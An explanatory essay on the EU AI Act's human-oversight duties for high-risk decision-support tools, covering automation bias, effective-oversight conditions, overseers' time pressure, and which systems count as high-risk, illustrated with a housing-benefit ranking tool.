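# Human oversight under the EU AI Act, and whether it fits decision-support tools

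## Decision-support tools and human oversight: the background

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are those it regulates most strictly because of their use (hiring or policing, for example) or because of the product they belong to, such as a medical device. While such a system is in use, there must be people who can understand it, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

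Many high-risk systems are decision-support tools, which give a score, alert, ranking or recommendation to a person who then decides. That person may have only a few seconds to respond, or a long queue of other cases, and can easily end up accepting the output without checking it properly. The oversight rule may therefore still matter, even though a person already stands between the output and its effects.

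### Advice and decisions

In an intensive-care unit, an early-warning program monitors patients and alerts a clinician when one appears to be in danger. A program that analyses head scans gives the radiologist the probability that the patient has a bleed. Recruitment software ranks applicants, and a human-resources manager chooses whom to invite. In all three cases, nothing happens to the patient or the applicant until somebody acts. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, stops a car without waiting for a person to act.

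Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision can depend on how an organisation uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguishes recommendations, which people will evaluate, from decisions, which a system produces without any human intervention. A suggested candidate to hire is a recommendation, but it becomes a decision once an organisation applies it automatically. On that view, the same ranking can be advice about the applicants whose files a manager opens and a decision about those the employer automatically rejects for falling below a cut-off.

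*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes what some researchers call "quasi-automation", in which a person formally makes the decision but accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, so the process is in effect automated. By the time the person decides, the software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. The EDPS does not class every decision-support tool as an automated decision-maker, and it disclaims any legal interpretation. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations to treat the tool as if it ran on its own and oversee it accordingly.

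### Why lawmakers want a person involved

The most obvious reason for human oversight is that software makes mistakes and a person may catch them. Under Article 14 of the Act, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain despite the Act's other safeguards (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). One of the lawmakers' explanatory notes, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, adds that people should be able to ensure that a system serves its intended use and to address its impacts over its lifecycle.

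Some errors that affect fundamental rights are hard to recognise. Software may handle typical cases well but treat an unusual person unfairly. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits claimant whose income records conflict with the income they declared, or who suffers hardship that no document shows. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) describes the hope that people will judge such cases better than software does and weigh ethical and social considerations that it misses.

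Lawmakers also want somebody to be answerable. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group drew up before the Act, list accountability and human oversight as separate requirements, but the two tend to go together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a pillar of accountability and warns that an organisation can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A person in that position may not feel responsible either. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings in a simulated task and does not settle who should be liable, but it does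 suggest that merely naming someone as responsible is a poor way to make them feel answerable.

Critics find the arrangement paradoxical because organisations often buy a tool expecting it to outperform their experts, then ask the same experts to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial automation in 1983, in a paper that the EDPS quotes at length. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed. In some studies operators caught a system's errors, while in others they missed them or overrode accurate or fair outputs.

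### Provider, deployer, overseer

The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider builds a system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, uses the system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines both terms. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system.

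The overseer of a decision-support tool is often also its user, but the roles can be separated. In the head-scan example, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, the users are the radiologists and emergency clinicians who read the flagged scans. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance. A hospital with enough staff can separate the roles this way, but elsewhere one person may have to do both jobs, and Sterz and colleagues point out that the two can then conflict. A human-resources manager who has to invite only the best candidates may find, as overseer, that the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

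Both jobs are open to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, including when it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias is much older than current AI and is well documented in aviation. They also believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. Laziness only partly explains the bias. If a tool is nearly always right, it is reasonable to move one's attention to other work, and after a long run without bad consequences this becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. A separate effect, anchoring, influences attentive people too. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Asking people to form their own view before they see the output seems to partly counter anchoring, but users like such systems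 less.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person "in the loop" takes part in every decision, while a person "on the loop" watches the system run and can step in. The phrases are common in AI policy, but writers use them differently. The 2019 guidelines, as reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and describe this as often "neither possible nor desirable".

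Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on whether the output would come about without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the process runs to its end by default and the person can only prevent, change or override the result, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. For example, if the operator falls asleep, software that needs approval to carry out a suggestion does nothing, while software that gives the operator a limited time to veto goes ahead.

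By this test, a judge who consults a reoffending score is in the loop, because no sentence follows until the judge decides. An operator who monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop. A driver cannot correct automatic emergency braking in the moment because it happens too fast, and can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Decision-support tools put their users "in the loop" almost by definition, but Baum and Laux argue that this does not amount to oversight. They describe an overseer as someone "on the loop", whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and who can thereby reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who must click "approve" in every case is necessary to the process but may not be overseeing anything. This is their own analysis, and Article 14 uses neither phrase. But the article specifically mentions systems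 that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so lawmakers evidently thought that such tools need oversight in addition to the human decision.

Whether a clinician is in the loop or on the loop depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the decision. An intensive-care clinician is in the loop for treatment but on the loop for alerts, because the software issues them, or fails to, without the clinician's help. If the software issues no alert for a patient in danger, nobody is prompted to make a decision, and only a clinician who is already looking will catch the omission.

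Baum and Laux see a design problem where one person has to fill both roles, and they propose two ways to reduce it. The organisation can add an independent overseer at a higher level who reviews patterns across many cases, or the interface can show users where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Neither position guarantees that oversight works. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

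The overseer needs the power to intervene, or "causal power", meaning that some action open to them must make a real difference to the system or its effects. The power required varies by system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. A stop button that does not work is only a pseudo-option. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

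The overseer also needs access to the relevant information, which the paper calls "epistemic access". This means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would bring about. An explanation attached to the output does not always supply this knowledge, and can do harm. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, some of them with machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the overseer may need to understand the system's input data, which Article 14 does not mention.

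The third condition is the freedom to act on one's own judgment. Sterz and colleagues call it "self-control", meaning that the overseer can settle on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, as does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The EDPS reads the condition in more organisational terms, requiring that staff be able to override the system without fearing consequences from their employer. The second reading probably matters more often for decision-support tools, because an adviser who is alert and able to override the system may still know that doing so means trouble with a manager.

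Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Someone with racist views who oversees university admissions could override the system to push down highly ranked applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also undermine oversight without any malice. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

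Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions, which connects their list to lawmakers' wish for someone to be answerable. On this account, an overseer who lacked the power, knowledge or freedom to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, whatever their formal role in the organisation.

The four conditions have already had some influence. The EDPS bases its advice to organisations on them, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to the design of overseers' jobs, on the grounds that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Their weakness is vagueness, since Sterz and colleagues grant that effectiveness comes in degrees but leave open how much of it a given setting requires. Gaube and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, instead define oversight as effective to the extent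 that it makes harms rarer and less severe. Results are the better measure where they have been counted, but counting them takes many cases and a reliable record of which outputs were wrong. The four conditions have the advantage that they can be checked for a single overseer before anything has gone wrong.

### Clock pressure and caseload pressure

Time is not on the list, but Sterz and colleagues class time pressure as a threat to two of the conditions. An overseer who has a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it in time, and may not reach the override button if the option lasts only a split second.

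Time pressure takes two forms. Under clock pressure, the event itself allows only seconds or minutes, as when two aircraft are converging. Under caseload pressure, no single case is urgent, but there are so many that each gets little time. Social media content moderators work under caseload pressure. The EDPS describes them judging within seconds whether an item that software has flagged is harmful, often while working for subcontractors in poor conditions. An employer can relieve caseload pressure by hiring people or lowering targets. Under clock pressure, the event sets the deadline, so improvements have to come from earlier warnings, clearer displays and training.

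Speed alone does not rule out oversight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worker who sees that a robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex, and they count this as a genuine decision. The worker has very little to work out. The EDPS similarly notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The test is whether the time available is enough for the judgment needed. The following sections apply this test and the four conditions to each case.

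### The EU texts

The AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and sector-specific laws all bear on these cases. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee, and Article 26 obliges deployers to assign that oversight to competent people. These duties cover only high-risk systems, a minority of AI systems, and they do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already applies, and its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The sector-specific laws include those on medical devices, machinery and aviation safety. The Omnibus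 also amended the machinery and aviation safety laws, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes. A single tool can fall under several of these laws. For example, a hospital's diagnostic software may have to satisfy medical-device law and the GDPR today, and the AI Act's oversight rules later.

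## What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The AI Omnibus postponed the oversight duties of providers and deployers but did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's website shows.

Suppose a city's housing office buys a tool that ranks applications for housing benefit by how urgently each applicant seems to need the money, and that the tool counts as high-risk. One official works down the list, reads each file and grants or refuses the claim. The official decides 60 applications in a 450-minute working day, which allows 7.5 minutes for each. The company that developed and sells the tool is the provider, the housing office is the deployer, and the official is the user. Since nobody else works on these claims, the official is also the overseer.

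### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design a high-risk AI system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In *Better together?* (2025), the KU Leuven legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi take "in use" to mean the whole time from first use to shutdown, because nobody can monitor or halt a system unless oversight is continuous. They add that the Act leaves unclear how long a person must spend on oversight and what should trigger a closer look.

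Paragraph 2's aim of reducing risks also covers misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. A busy official might take a low ranking as a sign that a claim is weak and refuse it after a glance. Anyone selling a ranking tool can foresee this, so the oversight measures have to address it even if the contract says the ranking only indicates urgency.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a button that moves an application up the list. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly review of some low-ranked applications. Either approach is enough on its own, but the provider must identify the measures before it puts the system on the market. Recital 72, in the version of the Act published by the Council of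 the EU, adds that the instructions for use should cover these measures and that the expected deployers should be able to understand them.

Corrêa and colleagues object that this arrangement gives most of the influence to the party that knows least about the workplace. The seller of the housing tool does not know how many files the official handles or whom the city serves. Article 72 lets a provider collect information from deployers once the system is on the market, but no provision requires them to design the oversight measures together beforehand.

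### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the housing tool, these would mean roughly the following.

| What the overseer must be able to do | From the provider | From the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A plain account of which applicants the tool ranks badly, such as self-employed people with irregular income; a view of rankings over time | Training on those limits, and hours in which to study the pattern |
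| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the instructions or on the screen | A workload that leaves room for doubt |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The main reasons behind each rank, and some measure of confidence | Guidance that a low rank means less urgent, and has no bearing on entitlement |
| (d) Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control for moving an application up or down | Permission to use it without asking first |
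| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to switch off the ranking and keep the files | A fallback, such as working by date of receipt |

The monitoring in point (a) is hard to do one file at a time. If the tool started to put nearly every self-employed applicant in the bottom third, the official could not tell from any single file. They would have to compare several weeks of rankings, which requires a suitable display and time away from the queue. The EDPS thinks software should do part of this work, and recommends that a welfare system recognise files that do not fit its criteria, alert a person and, if necessary, hand the case over.

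Point (b) is the only one that singles out tools that inform or advise a human decision-maker, but it demands very little. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the overseer need only be able to remain aware of automation bias, and that nothing in the article directly requires anybody to reduce it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The seller of the housing tool could arguably comply by adding a warning to the screen, even if the office's target of 60 files a day still encouraged the official to accept the ranking. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an inspector trying to prove over-reliance would have to show what an unbiased official would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament cited experiments on the bias and called for training and safety by design to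 overcome it, but the final recitals contain no such passage.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that the provider's design can make it impossible to judge a case before seeing the output. With the housing tool, for example, the official receives the files in ranked order and knows roughly where each one stands before opening it. Judging first would work only if the provider had included a setting that shuffles each day's batch.

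Interpreting a rank, under point (c), is harder than it sounds because the applicants in 10th and 40th place may differ slightly or greatly. The EDPS recommends that decision-support tools give confidence scores, which would help here. Explanations are less certain to help. Corrêa and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to treat an explanation as general evidence of a system's competence instead of making the effort to engage with it. They think the Act reflects only the benefits of explanations and not this side effect.

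Points (d) and (e) look easy to meet for a tool that only advises. The official can open the 52nd file first, or grant a claim that the tool ranked last, without touching the software. Whether the official feels free to do so depends on the office. For a ranking tool, a halt "in a safe state" means little more than going back to the old order of work, and the words "as appropriate" may allow the provider to give the off switch to a manager rather than the official.

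### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). This competence requirement is stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy. The amended Article 4 obliges organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4 AI Act AI literacy*). Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) interprets Article 4 the same way in its *AI literacy* guidance and adds that the Act sets no standard training. Offering a course may therefore satisfy Article 4, but Article 26 requires the housing office to make sure that its official is competent to oversee the tool.

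The Act does not define "support". In the version on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, the recital explaining the deployer's duties lists competence, AI literacy, training and authority, but not support. In the housing office, support could mean a technical helpline, a colleague to consult, or fewer files. An official who wanted more time would probably have to argue that it counts as support.

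Article 26 also requires the office to monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the office suspects that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This duty falls on the organisation, while Article 14 gives the overseer the ability to stop the system. The two are connected in practice because an office with one overseer will mostly learn of problems from that person. Financial institutions have a lighter monitoring duty, which they meet by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

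Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Staffing and caseloads seem to fall within that freedom. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the freedom comes with an obligation to work out and test the oversight tasks before assigning them, since only the deployer can do this. Their reading is sensible, but the paragraph does not state the obligation explicitly.

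### Impact assessments, explanations and fines

Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system listed in Annex III. The duty covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and organisations that use certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, but not systems for critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the instructions for use. This point does not require the housing office to show that the oversight works. The office must also state the period and frequency of use, but it could truthfully write "every working day" without mentioning the 7.5 minutes.

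The office sends the results to the market surveillance authority and must update the assessment when it considers that one of the elements has changed. If it had started with two officials and cut one, its description of oversight would arguably be out of date. On 16 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, running until 15 January 2027, on a template for these assessments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The duty to carry out the assessments takes effect with the other high-risk rules for Annex III systems. A question about caseload in the final template would put the official's 7.5 minutes on record with little extra work.

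Article 26 obliges the office to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, entitles some of them to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure is again an exception) and no other EU law already provides such a right. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

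Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so the official's involvement does not by itself remove the right to an explanation. But the office could reply that the official refused the claim on its merits and that the ranking played no part. An official who spent 7.5 minutes on the file may not know whether it did. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. An explanation could hardly do that if nobody knew what influenced the official.

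Under Article 99, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, member states set the penalties for breaches. These must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can include warnings. A guide for deployers on agentliability-eu.pages.dev puts the maximum fine for breaching substantive obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 99 also lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public authorities, so the housing office may face no fines. The penalties fall on organisations, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 places a duty on the official personally.

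### What the text leaves open

The Act does not define "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts the oversight requirement with those on documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy, where authorities can define a standard or a quality threshold and test against it. Suppose the housing tool badly misplaces three applications a day and the official notices one. This oversight could be called effective because it helps one applicant, or ineffective because it misses the other two, and the Act sets no threshold for deciding between these judgments. Standards bodies are drafting a European standard that should make the term more concrete.

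The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" adds a second uncertainty because it qualifies all five abilities. A provider could argue that a log of past rankings is disproportionate for a small office, and a regulator could reply that point (a) is worthless without one. Article 14 lists risk, autonomy and context as the relevant factors but gives no scale for measuring them.

Neither article mentions how much time an overseer needs, and neither do the recitals. Recital 73, in the Council of the EU's text, calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Its only remark about duration is that the two-person check that Article 14(5) prescribes for certain biometric systems should not cause unnecessary delays. Recital 91 covers what overseers should know and what they may do, but not how long they have. The EDPS, by contrast, advises organisations to give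 reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". It observes that organisations usually adopt these systems to speed up decisions, which is when the time for review tends to shrink. It also cites a 2017 paper by Cummings, according to which time-critical settings can make automation bias worse. The advice is not binding, and it leaves "sufficient" as vague as the Act leaves "effective".

The usefulness of the five abilities depends largely on how much time the official has. Suppose the housing official has 450 minutes a day for 60 files, and needs 5 minutes for a routine file and 20 minutes to check a doubtful one properly against the applicant's documents. The official can then check at most ten files properly (10 × 20 + 50 × 5 = 450), or one in six, however good the software's explanations and override controls are. If the tool makes a mistake on a file that looks routine, the official will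 probably never check that file properly.

A lawyer could still argue that the text implicitly requires enough time for review, since oversight that allows only a glance is hardly "effective" and "necessary support" could include a manageable caseload. A more promising route is for the provider to specify a minimum review time, or a maximum number of files per day, in the instructions for use as a measure for the deployer to carry out. Nothing in Article 14 appears to prevent this, and Article 26 would then oblige the deployer to follow it. But a provider that prescribed 20 minutes per file would struggle to sell to an office that has to get through 60 files a day.

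Corrêa and colleagues favour reading the Act as requiring sufficient time for overseers, judged for instance by the state of the art in their field. They also note that sector-specific laws can make up for the lack of a general rule on this in the Act. Without a general rule, however, an overseer's protection depends on the sector.

### When the overseer is also the user

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to someone, but does not require that person to be anyone other than the user. Lawmakers evidently saw that the two roles could overlap, since Recital 73 allows one of the two people who verify a biometric match to be the person operating the system. The Act does not require a second person for a tool like the one in the housing office.

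The overlap makes overrides hard to interpret. The official decides every file and will agree with the tool most of the time. The logs would show the same agreement whether the official had studied the documents for 20 minutes or accepted the ranking at a glance. A low number of overrides could mean that the tool is good or that the official has stopped checking. The Act treats the ability to depart from the output as central to oversight, but any human decision-maker already has that ability, so its existence proves very little.

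Because the two jobs overlap, they also compete for the official's time. If the official spent half an hour a day looking for patterns in past rankings, 420 minutes would remain for 60 files, or 7 minutes each. More thorough monitoring would leave even less time for each decision. The official would also be responsible for noticing any over-reliance on the tool, including their own. Corrêa and colleagues describe the people whom deployers appoint as overseers as the "last and weakest link in the oversight chain", and criticise the Act for not explicitly requiring organisational measures that would reduce the burden on them.

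An office can avoid much of this by giving the oversight to someone else. A team leader could take ten files a week, decide them without seeing the ranking, and compare the results. At 20 minutes a file, this would take 200 minutes and cover ten of the week's 300 files. A sample that small will not catch a rare error, but over several months it might reveal a consistent bias against one group. The official would still need most of the abilities in Article 14(4), because the team leader's review comes too late to help with today's applications. The Act permits this arrangement but does not require it.

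### A safeguard among several, and the person who takes the blame

The drafting can reasonably be defended, because the Act covers systems in hospitals, factories and public offices, and no fixed number of minutes could suit them all. Article 14 ties oversight to risk and context, which would justify stricter measures for a tool that affects whether people can pay their rent than for one with less at stake. The overseer is also not meant to be the only protection. The provider must meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and record-keeping, and the EDPS describes human oversight as one of several complementary measures. On this view, the official with 7.5 minutes per file is checking a system that the provider has already tested, so missing an error is a less serious failure than it seems.

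The Act's broad scope is a good reason not to set a specific timeframe for oversight, but a weaker reason not to mention time at all. Corrêa and colleagues accept that such a broad law could not set a timeframe, but they think it could have required sufficient time in light of each system's features. That requirement would have been no vaguer than "necessary competence", which lawmakers included.

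Human oversight may also weaken the other safeguards. The EDPS warns that organisations can come to rely on the overseer to catch errors and put less effort into testing. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, the companies behind it assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the recommendations with confidence.

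Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden, has a similar worry about public authorities. Fink's chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act is organised around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports Fink's argument that civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the understanding or the time to influence them, which sets them up for failure. Writers on automation call someone in this position a "liability sponge", because they take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

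The idea is older than the Act. *Moral crumple zones* (2019), a paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish that Corrêa and colleagues cite, compares the operators of automated systems to the crumple zone of a car. Just as the front of a car gives way in a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. Elish was particularly interested in emergencies in which an automated system suddenly hands control back to a person. People cope badly with this, as in the Air France crash that Elish mentions in a passage quoted by the EDPS. The housing official never faces such a handover, but the comparison still applies to blame, because the official's name is on the file if the tool wrongly pushes a family's application to the bottom and the family loses its home.

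The Act does not punish the official, since its duties and penalties apply to organisations. But Corrêa and colleagues observe that although the Act does not directly regulate liability, the way it divides oversight duties will affect who has to answer for a failure. An employer could discipline the official for poor oversight and cite the Act's list of abilities as evidence that the official should have noticed the problem. That list presumes "almost superhuman capacities", according to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. The criticism is a little unfair, because Article 14 only requires the system to make these abilities possible, and only where appropriate. However, an employer may overlook that distinction in a disciplinary hearing.

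Fink does not conclude that authorities should drop human oversight. As Leiden University summarises the argument, oversight works best when an organisation decides its purpose in advance and gives people tasks they can do well. People are not especially good at checking an algorithm's output for accuracy, but they can listen to those affected by a decision. In the housing office, the official might spend the spare minutes telephoning an applicant whose papers conflict, while somebody else tests the ranking on a sample of old files. This fits Article 14 imperfectly, because under point (a) overseers should be able to detect anomalies in the system. But the article refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so the office could divide the abilities between two people if it can afford the second.

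## Which decision-support tools are covered, and from when

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply to the housing office and its supplier only if the ranking tool meets the Act's definition of an AI system, falls into one of its high-risk categories and does not qualify for an exception. The supplier assesses this itself before selling the tool. Tools that reach the market early enough can also stay outside the rules for years, and some indefinitely.

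### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but does not have to. The outputs listed in the article include recommendations, so software that only gives advice can still be an AI system. It is usually harder to determine whether the software infers anything.

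Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Suppose the housing office replaced its tool with a spreadsheet that gives each claim ten points for rent arrears and five for each child, then sorts the claims by total. The spreadsheet would almost certainly fall outside the Act, although the official would still receive a ranked list and have no more time than before to question it. The Act's definition of an AI system depends on how the software produces its output, regardless of how heavily people rely on it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing, such as a database that filters records by fixed criteria.

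Some rule-based tools fall within the Act. The AI Omnibus added an annex that sorts AI systems into types for the bodies that certify them. One type is expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. A triage program that draws conclusions from several hundred medical rules may therefore count as an AI system even if it was not trained on data.

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act would apply, however, if a police force used an army's tool for ordinary policing. Article 2 also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

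### Regulated products and listed uses

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Diagnostic software can qualify because it can itself be a medical device. The Omnibus clarified that software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of a program that optimises combustion in a gas appliance. Its provider may market it as a way to save energy, but a fault could cause a fire.

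Among the products in Annex I, Article 14 applies directly only to those in Section A, which includes medical devices. Aviation is in Section B and has a separate regime. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B as well, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Even in Section A, Article 14 may not apply in full, because the Commission may limit individual requirements where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

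Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A tool used in one of these areas is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if it matches a listed use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an accounting firm whose software looks for signs of money laundering. The firm is meeting its own legal obligations, not acting on behalf of the police, so the software is not a high-risk law-enforcement tool. Article 14 would therefore not apply, even if an analyst there faced hundreds of alerts a day.

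Whether a tool matches a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Annex III covers tools that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The housing supplier might argue that its tool only puts claims in order and does not evaluate eligibility. On the European Commission's reading, a disclaimer saying so would not help if the supplier's brochures promoted the tool as a way to spot ineligible claimants.

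A deployer can also turn an ordinary tool into a high-risk one. If the housing office used a general-purpose chatbot to assess eligibility, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to design the oversight measures as well as staff them. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider must help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that employers could also become providers of a high-risk system if they build an AI agent to sift CVs.

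### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

The European Commission rejects the argument that a decision-support tool avoids the high-risk requirements because a person takes the decision. Classification under Annex III depends only on the tool's intended purpose, which a person's involvement does not change. A provider therefore cannot make a tool low-risk merely by requiring someone to approve its output. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) gives employers the same message and includes CV screening and candidate ranking among its examples of tools that may be high-risk.

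The Commission seems right that having a human decision-maker does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. Otherwise, tools that met Article 14's human oversight requirement would be exempt from it, and the requirement would apply only to tools that violated it.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its 2 February deadline. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reports that a senior official said in January that the Commission needed more time because the guidance had to provide legal certainty. The consultation was open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. Legal 500 still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret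 the Act authoritatively.

### The exception in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that does any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

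The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because the exception removes safeguards for fundamental rights. The exception does not apply to Annex I products.

The Commission's examples of systems that could qualify include one for visa offices that converts scanned documents to text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. Another, for benefits offices, gives the official references to the relevant legislation, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines, without analysing the claim.

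Small changes would bring either tool back into the high-risk class. The visa system would lose the exemption if it ranked documents by merit or labelled some "less useful". A benefits system that recommended an outcome for a particular claim would play a decisive role in the assessment, which the Commission does not regard as preparation. The Commission also does not treat software as "improving" a person's work if it checks a finished decision and proposes a substantially different one.

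Few decision-support tools within Annex III can therefore use the exception. The housing tool does more than a procedural task because it ranks claims, and more than a preparatory task because it evaluates each one. Its supplier could not qualify by selling the document sorter and the ranking as separate modules, because the Commission assesses modules together if their combined output materially influences individual decisions.

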